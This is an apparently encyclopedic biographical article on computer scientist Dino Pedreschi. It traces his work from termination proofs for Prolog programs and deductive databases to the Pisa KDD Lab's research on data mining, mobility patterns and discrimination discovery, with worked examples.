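# Dino Pedreschi: from logic programming to the Pisa KDD Lab

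## Education and research on logic programs, from 1982 to the mid-1990s

Dino Pedreschi is a professor of computer science at the University of Pisa. He and Fosca Giannotti built and led the Pisa KDD Lab, a data mining group that the university shares with Italy's National Research Council. Before that, he worked mainly on logic programs, which are written as if-then rules in formal logic and which a computer runs by searching for a proof.

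Pedreschi was born in 1958 in Castelnuovo di Garfagnana, in the province of Lucca. He graduated in information science from the University of Pisa in 1982 with top marks (110/110 *cum laude*) and received his doctorate in 1987, in the first cycle of Pisa's PhD in computer science. According to the university's *Dino Pedreschi* page, he became a researcher there in 1988 and an associate professor in 1992. He also held visiting posts at the University of Texas at Austin (1989–90), at CWI in Amsterdam, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science (1993), and at UCLA (1995). An older CV, the KDD Lab's *Pedreschi Dino*, lists long-standing collaborations with Krzysztof Apt at CWI on verifying logic programs and with Carlo Zaniolo at UCLA on logic in databases.

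The partnership between Pedreschi and Giannotti that was behind the later lab began before Pedreschi completed his doctorate. The two earliest papers on his page in dblp, an online bibliography, date from 1985, and Giannotti co-wrote both. Their co-authors were Vincenzo Ambriola and Franco Turini on "Symbolic Semantics and Program Reduction", and Antonio Albano and Renzo Orsini on "The Type System of Galileo".

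Turini also worked regularly with Pedreschi on logic programs, as did Paolo Mancarella and, from 1990, Antonio Brogi. One theme was negation, which has to be defined separately because the rules of a logic program state only what is true. In 1987 and 1990, Roberto Barbuti, Mancarella, Pedreschi and Turini proposed defining it by transforming the program. The other theme was building large programs out of smaller ones, the subject of "An Algebra of Logic Programs" (1988), by Mancarella and Pedreschi, and "Modular Logic Programming" (1994), by Brogi, Mancarella, Pedreschi and Turini.

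### How Prolog runs a logic program

Two rules are enough to join lists:

```
append([], Ys, Ys).
append([X|Xs], Ys, [X|Zs]) ← append(Xs, Ys, Zs).
```

Capital letters mark variables, `[]` is the empty list, and `[X|Xs]` is a list with first element X and remainder Xs. The statement `append(Xs, Ys, Zs)` means that Zs is Xs followed by Ys. The top line means that the empty list followed by Ys is Ys. The other line means that if Xs followed by Ys is Zs, then `[X|Xs]` followed by Ys is `[X|Zs]`. Logicians call a single statement such as `append(Xs, Ys, Zs)` an atom. They call the part of a rule to the left of the arrow its head and the part to the right its body.

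Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, answers a query by replacing atoms with the bodies of rules. Given `append([a], [b], R)`, it finds a rule whose head matches, fills in the variables, and replaces the atom with the rule's body. This leaves `append([], [b], Zs)`, with R now equal to `[a|Zs]`. The top rule matches this new atom, which makes R equal to `[a,b]`.

When a query contains several unresolved atoms, a selection rule determines which one to resolve next. Prolog always selects the leftmost. The rule does not affect which answers a complete search can find, but it can affect whether the search ends. Suppose a query asks for natural numbers that are at most 100 and also even. In that order, Prolog generates the 101 numbers from 0 to 100 and tests whether each is even. In the opposite order, it generates even numbers without end. Prolog also follows one branch of the search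 to its end before trying another, so an infinite branch can keep it from reaching an answer on a later one.

In 1979 the logician Robert Kowalski expressed the ideal of logic programming as "Algorithm = Logic + Control": the programmer writes the logic and the system handles the control. *Classes of Terminating Logic Programs*, a 2002 survey by Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Smaus, says that practice is far from this ideal and that programmers who ignore control usually end up with programs that are "hopelessly inefficient or even non-terminating".

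### Levels, models and the 1993 theorem

Pedreschi and Apt began working on the problem of termination during a stay in Austin. Their 1990 paper *Studies in Pure Prolog* gave the theory for programs without negation, and *Reasoning about Termination of Pure Prolog Programs* (1993) gave the full account. Pure programs use no built-in operations and no cut, the command that makes Prolog discard untried alternatives.

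They started from a 1989 result by Marc Bezem. A level mapping assigns every variable-free atom A a natural number |A|, its level. A program is recurrent if, for some level mapping, every variable-free instance A ← B₁, …, Bₙ of its rules satisfies |A| > |Bᵢ| for every i. Bezem proved that a program is recurrent exactly when every variable-free query terminates under every selection rule. The append program is recurrent because the length of the first list can serve as the level, and each step shortens that list by one element.

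Much ordinary Prolog code does not qualify. Apt and Pedreschi's example is naive reverse, a program that Prolog implementers often use as a benchmark:

```
reverse([], []).
reverse([X|Xs], Ys) ← reverse(Xs, Zs), append(Zs, [X], Ys).
```

To reverse a list, reverse everything after the first element and then put that element at the end. Prolog does this without trouble. But take the variable-free query `reverse([a,b,c], [c,b,a])` and a selection rule that picks the leftmost atom twice and the second from the left ever after. After two steps the query is

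```
reverse([c], Us), append(Us, [b], Zs), append(Zs, [a], [c,b,a])
```

and the selection rule now goes to the middle atom. Both Us and Zs are still unknown, so the recursive append rule can always suppose that Us has one more element, and then one more. The run never ends. By Bezem's theorem no level mapping, however clever, can make the program recurrent.

Apt and Pedreschi therefore asked for less. They call a program left terminating if every run that starts from a variable-free query and always takes the leftmost atom is finite. The order of the rules in the program plays no part in this. To match it they weakened Bezem's condition with the help of a model, which is an interpretation that makes every rule true: whenever the body of a rule holds in it, so does the head. A program is acceptable if there are a level mapping and a model I such that, for every variable-free instance A ←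 B₁, …, Bₙ and every i,

if B₁, …, Bᵢ₋₁ are all true in I, then |A| > |Bᵢ|.

The "if" is the only change from Bezem. Prolog reaches Bᵢ only after proving every atom to its left, and whatever it proves is true in every model. Cases in which an earlier atom is false therefore never come up in a run, so there is no need to check them.

Naive reverse passes this test. Give `reverse(xs, ys)` and `append(xs, ys, zs)` each the length of xs as level. For the model, let reverse hold between any two lists of equal length, and let append hold whenever the lengths of the first two lists add up to that of the third. (This is a crude model, in which `reverse([a,b], [c,c])` counts as true, but the rules do hold in it.) For a three-element list the rule becomes

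```
reverse([a,b,c], ys) ← reverse([b,c], zs), append(zs, [a], ys)
```

The head has level 3 and the reverse atom in the body has level 2. The level of the append atom is the length of zs, which the rule doesn't limit, so zs could have fifty elements and the atom level 50. But if `reverse([b,c], zs)` is true in the model, zs has two elements, so the append atom also has level 2. By the same argument, for a list of any other length n ≥ 1, the head has level n and both body atoms have level n − 1.

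The main theorem is that a program without negation is acceptable if and only if it is left terminating. To prove that acceptable programs are left terminating, Apt and Pedreschi track the levels of the atoms that Prolog still has to prove. Each step replaces one level with finitely many smaller ones. The collection may grow for a while, but the replacements cannot continue forever because the levels are natural numbers. For the converse, they define an atom's level as the number of nodes in Prolog's whole search tree for it, and take the set of atoms that Prolog can prove as the model. A rule's body is what remains one step after its head, so its search tree is smaller than the head's.

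That second construction is not a practical method, since finding such a level means running the program whose termination is in doubt. Apt and Pedreschi acknowledge this but say that list lengths are usually enough. They work through quicksort, which splits a list around its first element, sorts the two parts and joins them. The termination proof relies on the lengths of the two parts adding up to the length of what was split, but does not use the fact that the result is in order.

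Real queries also contain variables, as in `reverse([a,b,c], R)`. Such an atom is bounded if the levels of its variable-free instances stay below some fixed number. Here every instance has level 3. Apt and Pedreschi prove that every bounded query of an acceptable program terminates. The query `reverse(L, R)` is not bounded because it has instances of every level, and Prolog can run forever on it.

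### Objections and repairs

A proof of acceptability requires two guesses, the levels and the model, but checking them can be mechanical. When both depend only on list lengths, the check reduces to formulas about adding and comparing whole numbers, which an algorithm can decide. In 1992 Pedreschi and C. Pieramico had a program verify quicksort this way. Jeffrey Ullman and Allen Van Gelder, and later Lutz Plümer, had built methods that needed no human guesses but missed some programs that terminate. Any automatic method must miss some, because no algorithm can decide termination in general. Apt and Pedreschi instead chose a method that covers every left terminating program without negation but requires the user to find the levels and the model.

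How much that person must know about the program depends a good deal on negation. Prolog counts "not A" as proved when its search for A ends without a proof. Consider a game in which a position wins if some move leads to a position that does not:

```
win(X) ← move(X, Y), not win(Y).
```

This program terminates on a finite board without cycles, with levels that count the moves in the longest series still possible. But the model must now also be correct about what is false. Apt and Pedreschi require it to satisfy the completion of the negated part of the program, in which a relation holds if and only if some rule gives it. For the game, the negated part is the entire program, and its completion has exactly one model of the standard kind. Proving that the program terminates therefore requires knowing which positions win, which is what the program is meant to compute.

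Marchiori (1995), in *A Methodology for Proving Termination of General Logic Programs*, objected to this use of "too much semantic information". Elena Marchiori, who worked at CWI, split a program into an upper and a lower part, proved termination of one part with a condition like Bezem's, which needs no model, and used a model only for the other. The method covers the same programs as before with less work. Despite this objection, Marchiori calls the results of Bezem, Apt and Pedreschi "a main theoretical foundation" for the subject.

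Apt and Pedreschi objected to the artificially high levels that the 1993 condition required. In a program that lists the permutations of a list, the natural level of `perm(xs, ys)` is the length of xs. The 1993 condition raises it by one, only because the rule for perm also calls append and the level must drop there too. Each further layer of subprograms adds another unit. *Modular Termination Proofs for Logic and Pure PROLOG Programs*, their 1994 chapter, requires a strict drop only between relations that call each other recursively. For a call to a separate subprogram, it is enough that the level does not rise. They prove that this looser condition admits exactly the same programs, and they give theorems for combining the proofs of separate parts, so that a proof about append can be reused wherever append occurs. The proofs still need a model, though it can often be limited to simple facts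 about size.

Bossi, Cocco and colleagues, in *On Modular Termination Proofs of General Logic Programs*, credit the chapter with the first modular approach but find it not modular enough, because the levels chosen for one part must still fit those of the next. In their version, each part has its own level mapping and its own proof. Instead, they require a query for which every atom that comes up during the run is bounded in the part that defines it. Programs that keep strictly to declared inputs and outputs can guarantee this. The method still requires a model of the whole program.

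Negation also weakens the theorem: acceptable programs with negation always terminate, but the converse holds only for programs that do not flounder. Prolog can safely apply "not" only to an atom without variables, and a run that meets any other negated atom stops abnormally, or flounders. Apt and Pedreschi's counterexample is a single rule, `p(0) ← not p(X)`. Every variable-free query ends, by floundering, so the program is left terminating. It is not acceptable, because one instance of the rule has p(0) in the head and not p(0) in the body, and a negated atom has the same level as the atom. *On Termination of General Logic Programs w.r.t. Constructive Negation* (Marchiori, 1996) restored the equivalence by running programs under constructive negation, a procedure due to David Chan. The system answers a negated query with variables by negating the answers to the positive query, and floundering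 no longer counts as a way to stop.

One gap in the 1993 method is unrelated to negation. The method covers only programs that stop on every variable-free query. A short program that looks for a path through a network may stop on every network without cycles but run forever on some networks with cycles. The method cannot treat such a program, even if the programmer never intends to use it on those networks. Salvatore Ruggieri, also at Pisa, solved this problem by allowing infinity as a level. A head of infinite level satisfies the condition automatically, so the proof no longer has to deal with the unintended queries.

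### Verification with Ruggieri, 1994–2004

Pedreschi began publishing with Ruggieri in 1994. Their joint papers, as listed in dblp, soon went beyond termination to verification in general, which means proving that a program meets its specification. "Verification of Meta-Interpreters" (1997) concerns logic programs that run other logic programs, and "Verification of Logic Programs" (1999) is a journal article of about fifty pages.

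In the 2002 survey, Pedreschi and colleagues, including Jan-Georg Smaus of the University of Freiburg, divided logic programs into six classes according to the selection rules under which a program terminates for a given query.

- Strongly terminating programs stop under every selection rule. This is Bezem's class, and the survey finds its members either trivial or written to make a theoretical point.
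- Input terminating programs stop provided that no atom runs before its inputs are sufficiently known.
- Local delay terminating programs stop if the system works on the most recently introduced atoms first and holds back any atom that is not yet bounded.
- Left terminating programs stop under Prolog's rule. Schneider-Kamp, Giesl and colleagues, in a later paper on automated proofs, note that most automatic techniques aim at this kind of termination.
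- ∃-terminating programs stop under at least one selection rule. Ruggieri had shown that any fair rule will then do, that is, any rule that never neglects an open atom for ever.
- Programs with bounded nondeterminism have only finitely many successful runs, even if other runs go on without end.

An example of the last class is a program queried for a number that is both even and odd. The search doesn't stop under any selection rule, but the number of successful runs is finite, namely zero. Pedreschi and Ruggieri showed how to transform such programs into equivalent ones that stop under every rule. Each class in the list contains the one before it, although in the middle of the list this holds only under extra assumptions about inputs and outputs. The survey gives conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for every class except local delay termination, with some restrictions in the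 case of input termination. All the conditions use levels, and most also use models.

This line of work ended soon after. "On logic programs that always succeed" appeared in 2003, and the journal version of the work on bounded nondeterminism and a further chapter with Smaus on termination followed in 2004. By then, most of Pedreschi's papers were about data mining.

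## Deductive databases and the start of the Pisa KDD Lab, 1991–2004

Pedreschi came to data mining by way of deductive databases. An ordinary database stores facts. A deductive database also stores rules, and it derives new facts from both. Suppose a shop's database records that oranges are a kind of fruit and that fruit is a kind of food. Two rules cover every chain of this sort, however long:

```
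is_a(X, Y) ← category(X, Y).
is_a(X, Y) ← category(X, Z), is_a(Z, Y).
```

The system can then work out that oranges are food, although nobody entered that fact. The rules look like a logic program, but a deductive database typically runs them in the opposite direction from Prolog, starting from the facts and applying the rules until they produce nothing new. The basic language for such rules is Datalog.

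### The choice construct

A Datalog query has one fixed answer, but some questions have several acceptable answers and need only one of them. Arni, Ong and colleagues, in *The Deductive Database System LDL++*, give the example of a university where a student's adviser must work in the student's main subject. Jim Black studies electrical engineering, and two professors, Ohm and Bell, work in that field. An ordinary rule would list both as eligible. One extra condition makes the system pick:

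```
adviser(S, P) ← student(S, Major, Year), professor(P, Major), choice((S), (P)).
```

The condition `choice((S), (P))` allows only one professor (P) for each student (S). Black gets Ohm or Bell, and either result is correct. A professor can still have any number of students, unless the programmer adds `choice((P), (S))`.

To run such a rule, the system keeps a table of the choices it has made. If the table already pairs Black with Ohm and the rule then produces Black with Bell, the system discards the new pair, much as it would a duplicate.

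Krishnamurthy and Naqvi had introduced an earlier version of choice, which was too weak for recursive rules, meaning rules that refer to themselves, like the second `is_a` rule. In *Non-Determinism in Deductive Databases* (1991), Giannotti, Pedreschi, Domenico Saccà and Carlo Zaniolo replaced it with "dynamic choice", which lets a program make choices while a recursion is running, so that later choices depend on earlier ones. For example, a program can connect all the points of a network into a tree by starting from one point and repeatedly linking new points to those already in the tree. Choice ensures that each new point gets only one link back. If points a, b and c are all neighbours and the program starts from a, there are three possible trees: b and c both link to a, or b links to a and c links to b, or c links to a and b links to c.

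Corciulo, Giannotti and Pedreschi (1993) worked out how much this language can compute, in *Datalog with Non-Deterministic Choice Computes NDB-PTIME*, and Giannotti and Pedreschi (1998) published the journal version. NDB-PTIME is the class of queries that a computer can answer in polynomial time when any one of several acceptable answers will do. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the database. Datalog with dynamic choice expresses exactly these queries: a programmer can write every one of them in it, and cannot write a query that lies outside the class. (The class is not the same as NP, where a computer has to hit on a right guess. Here every completed run gives an acceptable answer.)

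Choice also helps with questions that have only one right answer. Plain Datalog cannot tell whether a set has an odd number of elements, even with the usual form of negation, because the elements have no order and a program cannot go through them one by one. Choice can arrange them in a chain by giving each element one successor and one predecessor. The program then marks every other element, starting with the first, and checks whether the last one is marked. The answer is the same for any order of the chain because the length does not change.

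*Semantics and Expressive Power of Nondeterministic Constructs in Deductive Databases* (Giannotti, Pedreschi and Zaniolo, 2001) ranks the forms of choice and related operators by what they can express. By then a small community of researchers was working on the subject. Pedreschi had coordinated a working group on non-determinism in deductive databases, sponsored jointly by the European Union and the US National Science Foundation, with four European and two American universities and research centres. In 1997 he and V. S. Subrahmanian of the University of Maryland wrote the preface to a set of journal papers on the subject. Pedreschi was also programme co-chair of Logic in Databases, a workshop in San Miniato, near Pisa, on 1–2 July 1996, and edited its proceedings with Zaniolo.

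Zaniolo's group at UCLA built dynamic choice into LDL++, a deductive database system. Arni and colleagues explain that the chain also gave LDL++ a general way to define aggregates, functions such as count or average that summarise a whole set. A program can follow the chain and update a running result at each element. Researchers in Pisa used aggregates to bring data mining into the database.

### The lab and its first agenda

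KDD stands for knowledge discovery in databases, the whole process of turning raw data into usable knowledge, with data mining as one step. The earliest known dated record of the Pisa KDD Lab is a notice of 21 July 1999 in KDnuggets, a data mining newsletter. In the notice, *new web site*, Pedreschi (1999) announced the lab's website and described a research group from the university's computer science department and CNUCE, an institute of the National Research Council (CNR). Giannotti worked at CNUCE and by 2003 was affiliated with ISTI, the CNR institute that now shares the lab with the university.

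Neither the notice nor Pedreschi's profile at the University of Pisa gives a founding year for the lab. The group was probably active by 1998, since Pisa course slides credit the lab with a tax project of 1998–99. However, the slides were made later and may apply the lab's name retrospectively. The profile calls the lab "one of the earliest" centred on data mining, but this is the lab's own description, and no outside source confirms it.

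In the notice, Pedreschi set out plans for a "Knowledge Discovery Support Environment" built on a logic database language. Analysts would use the same kind of rules for what they already knew about a business and for what the mining algorithms found, so they could reason with both together. The group also wanted to judge the results by measures suited to each application, and to turn those results into "business rules" that the end user could apply directly. Pedreschi, Turini, Giannotti and Giuseppe Manco reported on this environment in *Experiences with a Logic-Based Knowledge Discovery Support Environment* (1999), with two case studies, on supermarket sales and tax audits.

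### Supermarket sales

The supermarket system, Datasift, came out of a collaboration with COOP Toscana Lazio, a division of one of Italy's main supermarket companies. *Integration of Deduction and Induction for Mining Supermarket Sales Data*, a 1999 paper by Giannotti, Manco, Mirco Nanni, Pedreschi and Turini, describes the system. The researchers started from association rules, patterns of the form "baskets with A usually also have B". The famous example is that beer and nappies often end up in the same basket. Managers ask broader questions, such as whether a promotion has created a lasting habit, and a list of association rules does not answer them.

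Two rules in LDL++ are enough to find pairs of products that customers buy together:

```
pair(I1, I2, count<T>) ← basket(T, I1), basket(T, I2).
rules(I1, I2) ← pair(I1, I2, C), C ≥ 2.
```

The first rule counts the baskets T that contain both items, and the second keeps the pairs that occur at least twice. In the paper's toy data, three baskets contain bread, and two of those also contain milk. The rule "milk, therefore bread" has a confidence of 100%, because every basket with milk also has bread, while the reverse rule has a confidence of 67%.

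This is easy to read but slow on real data. Datasift therefore hands the counting to a specialised algorithm, which appears in the language as one more aggregate. The logic prepares the data, calls the algorithm and receives the association rules as ordinary facts, which further rules can then query. For the promotion, the analyst splits the baskets into those from before, during and after it, mines each group and writes:

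```
preserved_rules(L, R) ← rules_partition(promotion, L, R, _, _),
                        ¬rules_partition(before, L, R, _, _),
                        rules_partition(after, L, R, _, _).
```

This query finds the patterns that were absent before the promotion, appeared during it and persisted after it. It doesn't show that the promotion caused them, since a habit that began in the same weeks for another reason would also match. Other queries check whether a pattern linking oranges to spaghetti also holds between fruit and pasta in general, or rank patterns by how much customers spent on the baskets concerned. In data from late 1997, the link from pasta to fresh cheese held overall but varied in strength, peaking on 1 December and reaching a low the next day.

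Giannotti and colleagues argue that this is more flexible than adding mining commands to SQL, the standard database language, as several other groups were doing. Their evidence is a series of worked queries, which show that analysts could ask the system such questions but not that the answers improved sales.

### Choosing whom to audit

The tax study had a clearer measure of success. Tax authorities can inspect only some companies, and some inspections cost more than they bring in. *A Classification-Based Methodology for Planning Auditing Strategies in Fraud Detection*, which Francesco Bonchi, Giannotti, Gianni Mainetto and Pedreschi presented at the KDD conference in San Diego in August 1999, set out a method for choosing which companies to inspect. The details of the project with Italy's Ministry of Finance and SOGEI, its computing company, come from the University of Pisa course slides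 *Data Mining and Fraud Detection*.

The data covered about 80,000 companies, with 175 numerical attributes from tax returns, social security payments, electricity bills and other records. Inspectors had audited about 4,000 of the companies. The team estimated the cost of each audit with a formula based on the company's other attributes, and counted the audit as positive if it had uncovered more evaded tax than that. The team built decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple tests, to predict from a company's records whether an audit would be positive.

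A decision tree can wrongly recommend an audit that does not pay or miss one that would. The slides compare two classifiers, one tuned to avoid needless audits and the other to avoid missed ones, on a test set of 366 audits that inspectors had carried out.

| | Audits | Audits that did not pay | Net recovery (million euros) | Net recovery per audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All real audits | 366 | about 250 | 159.6 | 0.44 |
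| Tuned against needless audits | 59 | 11 | 141.7 | 2.40 |
| Tuned against missed audits | 188 | 98 | 165.2 | 0.88 |

(The figure of 250 follows from the error rates of 22% and 34% in the slides, which do not state it directly.) With the more selective classifier, the authorities would have kept 89% of the money with 16% of the audits. The less selective one would have brought in more money than all 366 audits, because it left out many audits that lost money.

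The team trained and tested the trees only on companies that inspectors had already picked out. The other 76,000 or so may behave differently, and only new audits could have shown whether they do. The research office of Italy's revenue agency, the Agenzia delle Entrate, later cited the four authors' work in an experiment with its own model. Among taxpayers with a high score from that model, 82% were evaders, compared with about 40% of the whole sample.

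### ExAnte

Finding products that supermarket customers often buy together is difficult because each extra product doubles the number of possible combinations. The standard algorithm, Apriori, starts with single items and works up to larger combinations. If a combination is too rare, every larger combination that contains it is also too rare, so Apriori skips those.

Analysts often want to add a minimum price, to see only combinations that bring in substantial money. This condition works the opposite way, because adding an item to a combination that is too cheap may make it expensive enough. Skipping the cheap combinations saves some counting, but the program may then fail to detect that one of them is rare and go on to examine all the larger combinations that contain it. Researchers had concluded that using one condition weakened the other.

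*ExAnte*, a 2003 paper by Bonchi, Giannotti, Alessio Mazzanti and Pedreschi, got round this by applying the price condition to the baskets themselves. If a basket costs less than the minimum, no combination inside it can reach it, so the basket can be discarded. The paper's example has nine baskets and eight items, a to h, with prices 5, 8, 14, 30, 20, 15, 6 and 12. The task is to find combinations that cost at least 45 and occur in at least four baskets. The table shows each basket with its total price.

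| Basket | At the start | After removing a, e, f, h | After removing g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b c d g: 58 | b c d g: 58 | b c d: 52 |
| 2 | a b d e: 63 | b d: 38, out | |
| 3 | b c d g h: 70 | b c d g: 58 | b c d: 52 |
| 4 | a e g: 31, out | | |
| 5 | c d f g: 65 | c d g: 50 | c d: 44, out |
| 6 | a b c d e: 77 | b c d: 52 | b c d: 52 |
| 7 | a b d f g h: 76 | b d g: 44, out | |
| 8 | b c d: 52 | b c d: 52 | b c d: 52 |
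| 9 | b e f g: 49 | b g: 14, out | |

Only basket 4 is too cheap at the start. Without it, a, e and f each occur in three baskets and h in two, so none of them can be part of an answer, and ExAnte deletes them everywhere. (With basket 4, a and e would each have occurred in four.) The deletions bring baskets 2, 7 and 9 below 45, so they are removed. That leaves g in only three baskets, and deleting it lowers basket 5 to 44, so that basket is removed too. The four remaining baskets all contain b, c and d, and nothing more changes. This already gives the answer, which is b, c and d together, at a price of 52.

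The paper includes a proof that this process never loses an answer or changes how often an answer occurs. It can, however, change the count for other combinations. Items c and d, for example, are not an answer because their combined price of 44 is too low, and the number of baskets containing both falls from five to four. This affects association rules, since the true confidence of "c and d, therefore b" is 80%, but the reduced data would make it 100%.

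ExAnte cut 8.5 million artificial baskets to about 278,000 in four rounds, using a minimum of six items per combination instead of a minimum price. This took 46 seconds on an ordinary PC of the time. Data from the lab's earlier supermarket project, with a minimum price of 100,000 lire (about 52 euros), took fifteen rounds to shrink from 17,306 baskets to 8,304 and from 2,010 items to 722. Apriori also ran much faster after ExAnte than alone. This is a fairly easy comparison, since Apriori alone ignores the extra condition. Tests against rival algorithms that do use it were left for later.

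Bonchi, Giannotti and colleagues give a plainer account of ExAnte in *Preprocessing for Frequent Pattern Mining through Data Reduction*, where they present it as part of a larger aim of the lab, to build a query language for data mining. The analyst would state which patterns to look for, and the system would find the fastest way to compute them. This is close to Kowalski's old ideal for logic programming.

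### University and conference posts

Pedreschi did this research while taking on more university duties. According to the University of Pisa, he headed the degree courses in computer science from 1997 to 2000. He became a full professor in 2000 and served as vice-rector for teaching until 2002. He is also a founder of Pisa's master's degree in Business Informatics, which trains data scientists across disciplines. The university's profile gives no date for the degree.

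The European conferences on machine learning (ECML) and knowledge discovery in databases (PKDD) both met in Pisa from 20 to 24 September 2004. The lab had presented ExAnte at PKDD the year before. According to dblp, Pedreschi, Giannotti, Jean-François Boulicaut and Floriana Esposito edited the proceedings of both conferences, a job usually done by programme chairs.

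## Mining data about people: movement, discrimination and social networks, 2005–2017

By the mid-2000s, phone networks, satellite navigation and shop tills were producing detailed records of daily life, mostly as a by-product of billing or navigation. Giannotti and Pedreschi co-wrote a history of the Pisa groups, *How Data Mining and Machine Learning Evolved from Relational Data Base to Data Science* (Amato, Candela and colleagues, 2018), which describes how these records changed the research. Card payments record what people buy, phones record where they go, search engines record what they want to know, and social media record their opinions and contacts. Social mining is the analysis of such records to learn how individuals and societies behave. Pedreschi's profile at the University of Pisa lists him among the founders of the field.

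In the lab's supermarket project of the 1990s, researchers had looked for products that were bought together. With records of the same person over weeks or months, they could study the customers themselves. In 2018, for example, Pedreschi, Giannotti, Riccardo Guidotti, Lorenzo Gabrielli and Anna Monreale published a paper on regularities in when people shop.

Data about people also bring risks that are mostly absent from data about shopping baskets. Amato and colleagues single out the risk that the analysis exposes someone's private life and the risk that others use its results to treat people unfairly. Pedreschi studied both problems alongside his work on mining.

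### Trajectory patterns

Much of the early work on movement belonged to GeoPKDD, a European research project on mobility data and privacy. One result was *Trajectory pattern mining* (2007), by Giannotti, Mirco Nanni, Fabio Pinelli and Pedreschi. A trajectory pattern is a sequence of places that many people or vehicles visit in the same order and with similar travel times. Amato and colleagues give this example:

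Railway Station → (15 min) → Museum → (2 h 15 min) → Castle Square

These could be tourists who go straight from the station to the museum, spend about two hours there and then walk to the square next to it. The times run from entering one place to entering the next, so the 2 hours and 15 minutes include the museum visit. The tourists may take different streets and come on different days.

The input is a set of trajectories, each a list of positions with their times. The analyst decides how many trajectories must share a pattern, how close two positions must be to count as the same, and how much the travel times may differ. *T-patterns*, a technical report by Giannotti, Nanni and Pedreschi on the same method, explains how the program then finds the patterns that meet these criteria.

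The program first needs a list of the places that matter. If nobody supplies one, it lays a grid of small cells over the map and counts the trajectories that pass through or near each cell. A truck that circles the same block ten times counts once. The program then grows a rectangle from the busiest cell, extending it left, right, up or down as long as the average count stays high enough and each extension takes in at least one more busy cell. When the rectangle stops growing, the program starts another from the busiest cell outside it. The finished rectangles are the places, and each trajectory becomes a list of the places it enters, with the time of each entry.

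Travel times vary from trip to trip, so the program looks for times that fit enough trips. Suppose one visitor takes 14 minutes from the station to the museum, another takes 17, and the analyst allows a difference of 2 minutes. Any typical time from 12 to 16 minutes fits the first trip, and any from 15 to 19 fits the second. If two trips are enough, the pattern's travel time is 15 to 16 minutes. For longer patterns, the program looks for combinations of times that occur together.

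Because places that are busy overall may be too coarse for a particular group of travellers, Giannotti and colleagues also wrote a version that redraws the places at every step. After finding the station, it keeps only the trajectories that pass through it, cuts off everything before that point and looks for busy places in what remains. This is still an approximation, because they judged an exact search intractable. An exact search would have to handle all the positions and times at once, which means eight numbers even for a pattern of three places.

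They tried both versions on 112,203 GPS positions recorded from 273 trucks in Athens. Both found a kind of round trip, but the version with fixed places merged the trip's last two stops into one large area. On artificial data, the running time grew almost in proportion to the number of trajectories, although the version with fixed places exceeded the one-hour limit at some settings. The tests show that the method is practical and finds plausible patterns, but not whether the patterns help anyone manage traffic. The researchers planned to test that in a larger experiment.

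In 2009 Monreale, Pinelli, Roberto Trasarti and Giannotti used trajectory patterns in WhereNext, which predicts the next area a moving person or vehicle will visit. University of Pisa course slides from 2023 still include trajectory patterns.

### Discrimination in decision records

In *Discrimination aware data mining* (2008), Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini turned to records of decisions about people, such as who gets a loan. *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery* (Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, 2010) gives the full account. The three researchers wanted to find discrimination by human decision-makers and by programs that learn from past decisions. If employers have kept pregnant women out of certain jobs, a program trained on their records may learn to do the same.

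Such discrimination can be hard to see. A bank might treat women fairly on average but rarely give older women a car loan. An analyst who doesn't already suspect this would have to check every combination of age, sex, loan type and other attributes. Association rules, which the lab had used to analyse shopping baskets, suit this kind of search well.

The researchers measure each rule by its extended lift. Let A be the protected group, B the context and C the decision:

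extended lift = confidence of (A, B → C) / confidence of (B → C)

Suppose a lender refuses 25% of all applicants in New York City but 75% of the Black applicants there. The extended lift is 75/25 = 3. If the analyst sets the threshold at 3, the rule counts as discriminatory.

The 25% covers everyone in the city, including the Black applicants, so the ratio understates the gap between them and the rest. If a fifth of the applicants are Black, the lender refuses 12.5% of the others and refuses Black applicants at six times that rate.

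The ratio also depends on which outcome the analyst counts. Ruggieri and colleagues used a public German data set of 1,000 bank customers with good or bad credit ratings. Among customers who wanted a used car and had no checking account, 96.3% had a good rating, compared with 84.6% of the married, divorced or separated women in that group. The ratio is 0.88, which looks harmless. But 15.4% of these women had a bad rating, compared with 3.7% of the whole group, a ratio of 4.15. When a decision has only two outcomes, the researchers therefore calculate both ratios and use the larger.

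That 15.4% is two women out of thirteen. Another rule, with an extended lift of 9, rests on equally thin evidence. Of 18 customers with large savings and one to four years in their jobs, two had bad ratings, and both were over 52. With a minimum of three customers per rule, the search produced 20 million rules that mention a protected group. Some will have high ratios by chance. In *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records* (2009), Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini added tests of statistical significance and a way to correct discriminatory rules in decision-making programs.

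Deleting race or sex from the data does not solve the problem, because other information can stand in for it. Suppose a lender's records contain no race, but show that it refuses 95% of applicants from postcode 10451, where 80% of residents are Black according to the census. If the applicants have the same racial mix as the residents, then out of every 100 applicants, 80 are Black and the lender accepts 5. Even if all 5 are Black, the lender refuses 75 of the 80 Black applicants, or about 94%. The refusal rate for the whole city is 25%, so the extended lift is at least 3.7. Lawyers call it indirect discrimination when a rule that doesn't mention a group still puts it at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended this.

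A high ratio does not prove that race or sex caused the decision. Francesco Bonchi, who had worked with Pedreschi on the tax project and ExAnte, made this objection in *Exposing the Probabilistic Causal Structure of Discrimination* (2015), written with Sara Hajian, Bud Mishra and Daniele Ramazzotti. They pointed out that people who bring a discrimination claim must show causation, whereas existing mining methods relied mainly on correlation. If a bank turns down people with low incomes, and the women in its records tend to earn less, the ratio for women will be high even if the bank never looked at anyone's sex.

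Ruggieri addressed causation in *Causal Discrimination Discovery Through Propensity Score Analysis* (2016), written with Bilal Qureshi, Faisal Kamiran and Asim Karim. Pedreschi joined them for the journal version, which dblp lists under 2020. The 2016 method compares each person with the 15 most similar people in the data, then corrects for the remaining differences. To study discrimination against women, it estimates each man's propensity score e, the probability that someone with his age, occupation, working hours and other characteristics would be a woman. It then weights him by e/(1−e) in the comparison.

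In the paper's invented example, a woman with a low income has 7 women and 8 men as neighbours. Four of the women and three of the men have low incomes, a difference of about 20 percentage points (4/7 − 3/8). If every man has a score of 0.5, each counts once and the difference stays the same. If the five better-paid men instead have a score of 0.8, each of them counts four times, the share of low-paid men falls to 3/23, and the difference grows to 44 points. The men who most resemble the women are then the better-paid ones, so the characteristics they share cannot explain the women's low pay. If the five have a score of 0, they drop out, only low-paid men are left, and the difference becomes −43 points.

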